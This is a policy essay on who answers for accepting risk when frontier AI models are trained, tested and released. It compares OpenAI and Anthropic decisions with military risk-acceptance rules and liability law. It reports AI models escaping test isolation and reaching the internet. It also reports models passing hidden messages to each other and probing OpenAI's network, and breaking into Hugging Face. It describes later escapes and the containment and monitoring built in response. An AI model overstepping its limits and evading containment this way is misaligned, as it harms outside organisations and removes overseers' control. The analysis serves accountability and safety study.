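OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though the model was harder to monitor, and withheld GPT-6.1 because of how it behaved. Together, these decisions suggest that OpenAI gives more weight to a model's behaviour than to how easily it can be monitored. This fits the company's view that alignment is the "primary lever" against misbehaviour and that monitoring is an additional layer. The danger is that a model that behaves badly and hides it well would look well behaved in tests, and its poor monitorability alone might not be enough to stop the release.

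### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

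The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

OpenAI fired them, and contact with METR was at least part of the dispute. The claims that they broke a clear rule and that OpenAI acted to protect its interests remain allegations. No public evidence connects the dismissals to GPT-6.1 Astra, although they came eleven days after the model's delay became known.

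OpenAI has a legitimate reason to control some information, since details of a safeguard can help an attacker defeat it. But an outside evaluator can do little if staff are afraid to talk to it. Haddon-Cave's idea of a just culture, set out after the Nimrod disaster, offers a way to judge the case. If the researchers knowingly shared material that they were required to keep inside the company under a written rule, OpenAI could fairly hold them to account. If they shared what METR needed in a way their managers disliked, their dismissal was a punishment for honest reporting. Publishing the rule and a description of what they shared would largely settle which of these happened.

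Even if OpenAI's account is correct, this could seriously affect future releases. Objections from its researchers helped stop GPT-6.1 Astra, but a colleague with doubts about the next model may now raise them more cautiously. The executive who decides whether to release it would then not know what that colleague had left out.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it to selected companies and other organisations so they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool.

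Version 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had just come into force, so the decision belonged to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic said the policy had not required the restriction, so the two executives held the model back on their own judgment and could have released it more widely without breaking the policy. They used good judgment, but the policy was weaker for not requiring the main precaution taken with the company's most dangerous model at the time.

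The arrangement resembles the imaginary drone's first flights, in which the launch crew stands behind a concrete wall. Anthropic accepted a risk for one group and one purpose and could learn from that before exposing anyone else. The participating organisations had agreed to take part and had experts who understood the danger, so this release comes closest to having the consent of those exposed. But a hospital that someone might attack by misusing the model had no part in the agreement.

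Anthropic also chose who would get the protection. A small software maker outside the group had to wait for others to find the flaws in its products. OpenAI's limits on Astra's cyber abilities create the same disadvantage. It seems justified when the alternative is to give attackers the same tool on the same day, but it grows the longer the restriction lasts, and Anthropic set no date for lifting its restriction.

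### Anthropic's pause on general releases

In an essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models, and the pause lasts until it can improve them. The pause delayed some launches, but Amodei did not name the models or say when the pause began.

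Several news reports confused the pause on releases with a separate delay in training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes a training delay of at least six weeks under a headline about a release. Johnson applies the six weeks to the release as well. According to the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the six weeks apply to the training of the next model, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, distinguishes the two decisions. The difference matters because the training delay has a provisional end date, while the pause on releases ends only when somebody judges the classifiers good enough.

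In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls Anthropic's recent steps voluntary and unilateral, which fits the company's policy of permitting voluntary pauses. Because Amodei signed the announcement, this is the easiest of all these decisions to connect to a person. But he wrote that "we" had paused the releases and didn't mention the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust or the Responsible Scaling Officer, who shares such decisions with him.

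The weakest part of the announcement is the condition for ending the pause. Amodei refers to a standard that Anthropic believes more capable models require, but the published accounts give no figure, such as the share of attacks that the classifiers must stop. The executives who imposed the pause can therefore end it whenever they are satisfied, and an outsider could not tell whether they did so because the classifiers had improved or because they had become impatient.

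Outsiders also cannot easily confirm that a pause has delayed anything. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the training delay might just be a natural gap between training runs. The release delays are open to the same doubt, because Anthropic had not announced dates for the models it held back. Johnson reports that evaluators from METR and two other organisations now work inside Anthropic with access similar to that of employees. They could probably settle the question if the company let them publish their findings.

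Amodei argued that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem worried. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading only that month, rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to other parts of the essay, but the rise does not support the common claim that shareholders will punish a company for being careful.

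### Which of the seven elements are public

The table compares the public record of each decision with five elements of a complete acceptance. These are the first four and the sixth, which is conditions with an end date. The last two rows are refusals, which accept no risk from a release, but the same elements show how easily an outsider could check them.

| Decision | Named person | Source of authority | Statement of the risk | Evidence | Conditions and end date |
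|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | No | No published rule | A list of known flaws | Little | Research preview, no end date |
| GPT-4 test in India | No | Unclear, since the joint board had not evaluated it | None | None | One country, no known end date |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | No | Google's framework, which names no single office | Came about three weeks late | Safety results came about three weeks late | "Experimental", no end date |
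| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No, but the policy leads to two executives | Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes, mostly in words | Detailed | Selected users, no end date |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | No, but the framework leads to Altman or a delegate | Preparedness Framework | Yes, without an overall probability | Detailed | Limits on cyber abilities, no end date |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld in September 2026 | Jain explained it, but may not have decided it | Probably the Preparedness Framework | One general reason | None | None |
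| Anthropic's pause, November 2026 | Amodei announced it | Responsible Scaling Policy, which permits a pause | One general reason | None | Until the classifiers improve |

The committee's two delays are not in the table because only their number and the body that requested them are public.

Companies now publish far more about risks and evidence than they did in 2022. An outsider can read about Astra's weaknesses in some detail, which was impossible when ChatGPT was released. Companies have made much less progress on naming who decided to accept the remaining risk. None of the releases had an end date, so each can continue until somebody decides to stop it.

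The fifth element is the agreement of those exposed to the risk, and only the organisations that chose to use Mythos Preview gave it. The Safety and Security Committee could in principle speak for the public, because its duty is to OpenAI's mission, but it would have to announce what it agreed to before its approval could count as the public's consent.

The seventh element, consequences for the signer, is missing from every case. No public account describes a penalty for anyone who approved a release too early or skipped a review. The people who lost their positions in these disputes include Altman, who returned within five days; Toner, who had voted to remove him; and three researchers who had no authority under OpenAI's published rules to approve a release.

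## Risks taken inside AI companies before release

AI companies run their models for weeks or months before deciding whether to release them. Training, testing and staff use can each harm people outside the company. In July 2026, while trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability, OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet, broke into part of Hugging Face's systems and copied some private data.

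The model that did most of this was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so even a well-organised release decision would never have covered it.

### From the first signs to disclosure

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed a model exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet, neither of which it was supposed to do. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI mentions no decision in response. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, describes OpenAI as seeing models escape in late May and letting the evaluation run, but in OpenAI's account, the judgment that the evaluation could continue came a month later.

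On 27 June a security tool detected suspicious activity in OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to the hacking test and found that the models were using an internal service to leave each other messages. The models were also probing OpenAI's own network, which was not their assigned target, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Their advice is understandable, because models are told to attack computers in a hacking test and responders therefore expect to see signs of an attack.

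The models' activity then crashed the internal service on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that the models had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Within about a day, the models found another way onto the internet.

Responders had noticed the messages on 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders in charge of the response in early July did not know about them or understand their significance. Whoever restarted the tests may therefore have thought the problem was a faulty piece of software and that repairing it was enough.

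The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and the next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether its own data was safe. After a new alert on 19 July, OpenAI traced the break-in to its own models. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July, soon after it understood what had happened but a week after the break-in had ended.

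OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August. In the technical report, it said some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it said they "should have". With the second wording, OpenAI admitted a failure and not just a missed opportunity, but neither account identifies whose failure it was.

### Who had the authority to continue

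As chief executive, Sam Altman had the authority under the Preparedness Framework to accept the risk of continuing the tests, but there is no public evidence that anyone asked him to do so in June or early July. The regular reports to executive leadership that OpenAI describes came after it had identified the scope of the problem.

The on-call staff assessed the danger and gave advice, but OpenAI does not say who received it or whether anyone with more authority considered it. The test continued, so in practice their advice served as the decision. Somebody must also have allowed the tests to restart on 7 July, but OpenAI says only that they "resumed".

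OpenAI's rules did not clearly require anyone to sign off on the risk. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical threshold. The risk process in the Frontier Governance Framework applies to released models but only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight. That danger was present in July, but one could argue from the wording that a research prototype was not one of those cases.

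OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause a run, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. These are the right questions to settle, and the promise suggests that nobody had settled them before the incident.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a total of six days of work at OpenAI's offices, but it covers the models' behaviour, not the decisions people there made. OpenAI is reviewing its own response separately, so almost everything the public knows about those decisions comes from OpenAI itself.

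### What the military rule would have required

The US military requires an official to accept a risk before exposure to it, even during tests. So the imaginary drone's crew would need a new acceptance from an official before launching it without the concrete wall.

OpenAI relied heavily on its isolated environment to contain the models because it had deliberately switched off other protections to measure their full abilities. It later found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The most dangerous version of the model was inside the company, and no customer could have used it.

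Under the military rule, if engineers had listed escape as a hazard, someone would have had to accept the risk of the first hacking test with those protections off. After late May, engineers could hardly have omitted it, because a team had seen models reach the internet. The rebuilt service of 7 July was a new configuration, so someone would have had to accept the risk again.

Signing a statement of the risk might not have prevented the break-in, because an official who read on 7 July that engineers had found and repaired the flaw might reasonably have approved the restart. Preparing the statement might have helped more than signing it, since a proper one would also have had to include the sightings in May and the messages in June, which the leaders apparently did not know about.

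The military also requires agreement from the command responsible for the people exposed to a test. Hugging Face could not have given this agreement, because nobody knew that the models would attack it. An AI company could instead give a senior security official outside the research teams the duty to represent outsiders and the power to refuse a test. This would be weaker than real consent, because the official would still work for the company, but someone would at least have had to ask what would happen if the isolation failed.

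### The pauses and the new controls

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, and of models derived from it. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason for slowing down: on 7 August the company determined that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

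The best of the new rules is that when one of the most severe alerts arrives, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This reverses the default from 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it.

The new arrangements soon failed. On 20 September another internal research model escaped a restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and nobody ended the run by hand until about two and a half hours later. That is five times as long as the new rule allows for the most severe alerts. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the automatic shutdown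 would work.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the security upgrades made after July had proved insufficient. The second pause, which OpenAI dates from 20 September to 1 October, was broader than the first and covered training, evaluations and the use of its most capable models with tools. OpenAI made ending the pause conditional on validating its repairs and completing further attacks on its own defences. It also decided to abandon the escaped model's training and start a new run.

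During the autumn, OpenAI moved frontier training offline and built a central system for stopping models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how this system connects all the research jobs that run models and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system breaks down, it stops the models too. The system addresses the mechanical failure of September but would not have helped in June, when the staff could have stopped the test and advised against doing so.

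OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes using the company's strongest models to attack its new containment. The models found ways past some of the barriers, including new routes to the internet. Learning this from a planned attack is much better than learning it from Hugging Face, but the findings also mean that whoever approves a training run still accepts some risk of escape.

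OpenAI has been clearer about these controls than about who operates them. As far as its public statements show, the decisions now work as follows:

| Decision | What OpenAI asks for | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a frontier training run | Structured safety documents, under the early guidelines of 28 September | Not stated |
| Restart paused work | A check of each job against the new security requirements | Not stated, though OpenAI has promised clearer rules |
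| Continue after a severe alert | Proof within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm | The safety, security and research teams on call |
| Move a model from research to staff use | A review, with alignment tests and close monitoring | Not stated |
| Release a model | The Preparedness Framework's reports and a recommendation | The chief executive or a delegate |

The September guidelines could become the most important of these, because they apply before a model has done anything. OpenAI writes that safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star", so for now a run can presumably continue without one. Somebody has to decide how much less is acceptable, and whoever does so accepts the remaining risk.

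The Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee are part of the process that reviewed the repairs after July. OpenAI does not say whether either had to approve a restart.

### Review before staff use

Responsibility is easier to trace to a person under Anthropic's rules, because the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions between Risk Reports. Two executives approve the reports, which can also cover internal models such as Model 2, even if no customer will ever use them. But months pass between reports, so staff may have used a model for some time before the executives approve the report that covers it.

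Before widespread internal use of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also set aside 24 hours to examine the model's alignment, which it had not done for earlier models. A day is enough to run many automated tests and catch an obvious problem, but it leaves little time to find behaviour that appears only in long tasks or after weeks of use. The review therefore works best as a first check followed by close monitoring.

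Neither company's review of staff use would have covered the most damaging events of 2026. TechSpot reports that Anthropic has admitted its models escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* adds that Meta has disclosed a similar incident. These incidents all happened during evaluations, which normally take place before most staff can use a model. Because evaluations are meant to supply evidence for later decisions, it is easy to forget that running one also requires a decision.

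The first approval should come before a capable model first runs with tools or any possible route to a network. A model at that stage can be more dangerous than the finished product because it may not have completed its safety training.

### Would signatures stop research?

Researchers at a frontier company constantly start experiments, most of them harmless. If an executive had to approve each one, either research would become very slow or the executive would sign without reading. The second outcome may be worse, as the Nimrod's safety case showed. OpenAI's experience gives some support to the concern about slower research. After July it examined paused jobs one by one, and it reports great cost and delays to its frontier research. Its expanded monitoring alone uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models.

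But most of that cost comes from rebuilding and monitoring the systems, which OpenAI considers necessary whoever signs the approval. One approval can also cover a whole class of experiments. For example, a single approval could have covered all 898 tasks in the hacking test for one environment, one model and one set of protections. The US Army's group safety release for small commercial drones works similarly.

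The military also matches the signer to the risk, which keeps routine decisions away from the top. An AI company could use three levels:

1. A standing written approval covers experiments with weak models, or with no tools and no network.
2. A research manager approves capable models that use tools inside tested isolation. The approval names the configuration and expires after a few months.
3. A senior official outside the research team approves hacking tests with protections switched off, and any restart after a model has escaped.

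OpenAI already sorts its work in a similar way. It applies its strictest security to Astra and all cyber-related jobs, and requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools during training or evaluation. The company would mainly need to assign an official to each level, which would be a much smaller burden than the safeguards.

Someone has to choose the level, and researchers in a hurry will be tempted to choose a low one. Even careful staff can misjudge, and those on call on 27 June would probably have rated the danger as modest. Some events, such as unauthorised internet access, should therefore raise the level automatically. Under such a rule, the sightings in May would have reached a senior official about six weeks before the break-in.

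An on-call engineer should be able to stop a test without approval. Stopping one by mistake loses the company some computing time and a researcher a day, but if the engineer lets a dangerous test continue, much of the damage may fall on people who have never heard of the test.

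## What the law requires and who answers after harm

The new AI laws put duties on companies and mostly let each company choose who decides on a release. Military rules specify which official accepts a weapon's risk, but other laws make it very hard for an injured US soldier to sue that official or the government.

### Laws on releasing a model

Five sets of rules affect the decision to release a frontier model in the United States or Europe:

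| Rules | Can they stop a release? | Penalty | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | No | None | Only the company, if it takes part |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No | Up to $1 million per violation | Only the company |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Only the company |
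| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, enforceable since August 2026 | Not beforehand, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model later | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company, which assigns duties to posts |
| OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general, October 2025 | Yes, through a board committee | No published scale | The company, its directors and the committee |

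The executive order is the weakest of these. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify. The order rules out using this arrangement to create a mandatory licence or clearance.

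Officials examined GPT-6 Astra before its release, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said they had not asked for any changes. But the release did not require their approval, as The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) points out. They may have been satisfied, or they may have seen little point in objecting to a release they couldn't stop. A NASA specialist, by contrast, has to state whether they concur, so there is less need to guess what they think. Still, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), suggests that the executive order could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

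### California and New York

SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe the internal governance that ensures staff carry it out. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model. The law targets catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

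The company must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and began in a hacking test, so lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI had to report it.

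The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because California can fine them for breaking a precise promise but hardly for breaking a vague one. Not For Private Gain found an example in OpenAI's two frameworks. The older one provides for outside evaluators to test models and safeguards, while the one written for legal compliance says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts. Companies have the same reason to avoid naming a decision-maker. If a framework required the chief executive to sign every release, each missing signature would be a violation.

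Not For Private Gain also mentions unproven allegations that OpenAI broke California's law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. If the state's attorney general pursued them, the case could show how closely a company must keep to its published promises.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a statement of compliance, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. This requirement has a precedent in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which makes the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed US companies personally certify their financial reports.

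New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. It requires companies to report a safety incident within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that clause. "Unreasonable" would have been hard to define, but the clause would have put a legal limit on the risk a company could accept. Without it, New York regulates what companies write and report about their decisions, as California does.

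### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts binding duties on developers of the most capable models, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet those duties. Meta declined to sign the code but still has to comply with the Act.

The code comes closest to requiring a real risk acceptance. Before a company puts a model on the European market, it must decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable and send a Model Report to the Commission's AI Office. The report must include much of what an investigator would want to know: the justification for that decision, the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and how the company decided to proceed.

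The code also requires the company to assign responsibility for these risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model text for companies to adapt, divides the work into oversight, ownership, support and assurance. The code suggests that a board committee handle oversight and that executives such as the head of research be the risk owners, but the company chooses the posts and doesn't have to publish the names of the people who hold them. OpenAI's framework does not identify a risk owner.

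Companies have to publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. An official in Brussels may therefore know how OpenAI decided to release Astra when Astra's users do not. Keeping the full report confidential protects security details, but that isn't a reason to withhold the name of the person who approved a release.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to run its own evaluation of a model if the company's documents are insufficient or its scientific panel raises an alert. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Next Web describes the evaluation powers as "post-market powers rather than gates". A recall order would achieve little once thousands of people had downloaded the model's weights.

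### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. This gave California and Delaware leverage when OpenAI wanted to restructure in 2025. According to Not For Private Gain, the two states' attorneys general obtained 20 concessions, set out in a memorandum of understanding with California and a statement of no objection from Delaware.

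These agreements affect the decision more directly than any of the statutes. Because they bind directors to OpenAI's mission on safety questions, a director who votes for a costly delay can cite them to angry investors. The company also had to adopt its old charter, in which it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI has not explained how it would keep this promise.

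The agreements bind only OpenAI, and they give the Safety and Security Committee, rather than one person, the power to halt a release. They require an annual public report on the company's progress towards its mission, with the first due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to disclose when and how the committee has delayed models. That disclosure would make the agreements much easier to enforce.

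### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that Altman knowingly accelerated the May 2024 launch of GPT-4o and bypassed safety protocols. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they say he moved the date forward to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible". Time reports that, according to their lawyers, OpenAI tested for a week instead of months.

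The complaint also concerns a change OpenAI made to ChatGPT's instructions five days before the launch. The parents say that under the old guidelines ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide, while under the new ones it had to stay in the conversation without encouraging self-harm. They may be overstating the change, because the old guidelines, as reproduced in the complaint, required refusal for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which is narrower than any discussion of it.

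The parents' criticism of the testing is stronger. They infer from a later OpenAI document that the company tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single messages, although people often talk to it for hours. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. If the parents are right about the tests, whoever approved the release may have seen excellent scores from tests that barely reflected how a distressed teenager would use the model.

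OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that ChatGPT did not cause the death, that it directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. TechSpot reports that OpenAI also argues he misused the product and broke its terms of service. The causation argument is serious, and a court will have to read the full conversations to settle it. The misuse argument is weaker as a matter of safety, because ISO/IEC count predictable misuse as part of a product's risk, and it was predictable that some teenagers would talk to a chatbot about suicide.

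In February 2026 a judge joined the case with eleven others, a move that OpenAI supported and Raine's father opposed. The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026), also paused all twelve until a trial judge could be assigned. In October lawyers expected four new cases to join the group, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). A federal court could reach some of the same questions sooner. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over two deaths, according to *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (Daily Journal, 2026).

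### Suing people whose names nobody knows

The Raines are also suing ten OpenAI employees whom they cannot identify, listed in the complaint as "John Doe Employees 1-10." The Raines allege that these employees authorized the shortened tests or overruled recommendations to delay the launch, and say they will add the names later. A signed risk acceptance would have identified at least one of them. It might also have protected employees who objected, by recording their objections.

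Other plaintiffs have the same difficulty. The estate in a Connecticut murder-suicide case alleges that Altman "personally overrode safety objections" and that Microsoft approved the 2024 release despite knowing that tests had been shortened, according to Fortune (2025). The estate, too, is suing unnamed employees and investors. The Florida Attorney General, who sued in June 2026, alleges that Altman "personally directed" ChatGPT's design, safety policies and deployment.

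The word "personally" matters because an executive is generally liable for taking part in a wrong, not merely for holding a senior post. The case against the company is easier to prove because, under strict product liability, the Raines must show that a defect in ChatGPT caused their son's death, but not that any particular person was careless. They could therefore win against OpenAI without proving who approved GPT-4o.

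SB 53 and the companies' safety frameworks deal with catastrophes, while most of the families in these cases are suing over one death or one person's mental illness. The companies' most formal release procedures therefore don't cover the kind of harm they have been sued over most often so far.

State governments are now trying other legal arguments. According to Bernard and Hendrix, eight attorneys general filed suits on 14 October 2026, mainly accusing OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. The attorneys general cite the Hugging Face incident as one of the dangers, and Iowa added a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI has not made public who allowed those tests to continue, but a court could examine this if Iowa's claim goes to trial.

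### Why injured US troops can rarely sue

In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the US Supreme Court ruled that service members cannot sue the federal government for injuries that arise from their service. The ruling decided three cases, including one in which army surgeons had left a towel inside a soldier. The Court reasoned partly that Congress had already provided compensation through military benefits. Later judges added that lawsuits would damage discipline.

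Suing the responsible official doesn't get around this. Under the Westfall Act of 1988, the government takes the place of a federal employee sued for negligence at work, and the *Feres* rule then blocks the claim. If the imaginary drone's motor jams and injures a member of its launch crew, the crew member would receive medical care and disability benefits but couldn't sue, even if they knew exactly which executive accepted the risk. Foreign civilians near the fighting usually can't sue either, because Congress excluded combat activities and injuries in foreign countries from the law that allows negligence claims against the government.

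Critics of the rule include the conservative justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas, who argued that the Court had added an exception to the law that Congress never wrote. In 2019 Congress let service members claim compensation for military medical malpractice, but through the Department of Defense rather than the courts.

The argument about discipline is strongest for decisions made under pressure. A commander who has two days to decide on an unproven jammer should not have to worry about a trial five years later. The argument is much weaker for an office that leaves a known fault in an aircraft for a decade, as the Osprey program did. Its officials had plenty of time to think, and a lawsuit against the government would not have disrupted command in battle.

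### When the contractor is protected

An injured service member can sue the manufacturer, but *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) limits this. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off the coast of Virginia in 1983 but drowned in the aircraft. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded him $725,000. The Supreme Court set aside the appeal court's ruling against him and sent the case back, but by five votes to four it adopted a defence for contractors. A manufacturer is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if:

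1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The manufacturer warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The majority reasoned that choosing a military design means weighing safety against combat performance, which is the government's job. It also reasoned that if juries could hold contractors liable for those choices, the contractors would pass the cost on to the government through higher prices.

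The third condition is useful because a manufacturer that hides a hazard risks losing its protection. But when everyone follows the rules, an injured soldier can be left with nobody to sue. If the drone's manufacturer discloses that the motor can jam, the government approves the design anyway, and an executive accepts the risk in writing, that record helps the manufacturer prove that the government knew about the hazard. *Feres* then protects the government from the soldier's suit.

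This defence would probably not help OpenAI with ChatGPT, because looking at a model for up to 30 days is very different from approving its specifications. A company that sells a model to the armed forces would have a better argument, but it would still have to show that the government approved reasonably precise specifications. Officials can specify the diameter of a bolt, but it is less clear how they could specify the behaviour of a trained neural network. A court might therefore find that they had approved the purchase but not the design.

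### What British troops can claim

British service members have been able to sue the Ministry of Defence since 1987, but not for negligence in the heat of battle. *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013) concerned how far that exception extends. Some of the claims came from relatives of soldiers killed by roadside bombs in lightly protected Snatch Land Rovers in Iraq. Others arose after one British tank fired on another in 2003, which the claimants blamed on a lack of identification equipment and training.

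The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that human rights law protects British soldiers serving abroad. By four votes to three, it also let the negligence claims continue. The majority held that combat immunity does not automatically cover decisions about equipment and training made far from the battlefield, but warned judges against imposing unrealistic duties on the armed forces. The dissenting judges feared that courts would second-guess military decisions they were badly suited to assess.

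The Court ruled only that the claims could proceed, not that the ministry had been negligent. Under this ruling, a decision in London to send out an untested vehicle is easier to challenge than an order given under fire. In 2017 the ministry settled the Land Rover claims, and the Defence Secretary apologized for delays in replacing the vehicles. Parliament has since set a six-year limit on most claims from overseas operations, which could block claims by families who learn late what officials knew.

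British safety inspectors cannot prosecute the ministry, because it is part of the Crown, but they can prosecute its employees, including duty holders. Military courts can also try individuals. In 2018 a court martial convicted a captain of manslaughter and a more senior planning officer of negligence over a live-firing exercise in Wales in which stray bullets killed a soldier. Like duty holders, both officers were responsible for an activity rather than for buying equipment.

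### What happens to the people who sign

In the United States, too, the penalties tend to fall on commanders. In July 2020 an amphibious vehicle sank off California, killing eight Marines and a sailor. Investigators found that the vehicle was in poor condition and the troops were inadequately trained. The Marine Corps dismissed the battalion commander and the commander of the larger unit, and later removed a general from the post he had since taken, after which none of them could expect another important command.

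Public cases of an acquisition official losing a post for accepting a safety risk are much harder to find. One reason is that the signer has often changed jobs or retired before the accident. Another is that military law punishes neglect of duty, which doesn't include reading the evidence and making a reasonable judgment that turns out badly. That protection is right, because nobody would sign honestly if every bad outcome ended a career. But an official who signs without reading the evidence also seems to face little risk of punishment unless an inquiry as thorough as Haddon-Cave's exposes the failure.

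### Named signers and liable companies

A US military official who accepts a serious risk signs a form and has almost no reason to fear a lawsuit, because the law protects them. OpenAI faces lawsuits from families and nine states, and the public still doesn't know who approved GPT-4o. Legal exposure probably helps explain the difference. A company's lawyers would see a signed statement that a model may sometimes reinforce a user's suicidal thoughts as the best evidence a family could have in a lawsuit.

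Immunity has a serious drawback as a way to get better records, because it takes compensation away from the people who were hurt, and it isn't necessary. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act punishes executives for knowingly certifying a false report, not for their companies' losses. A law on AI releases could similarly penalize a missing or dishonest signature while keeping the company liable for the harm. An honest executive would then risk little by signing, and a family would not have to sue ten unnamed "John Doe" defendants to find out who had made the decision.

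## Writing a release decision that can be traced to a person

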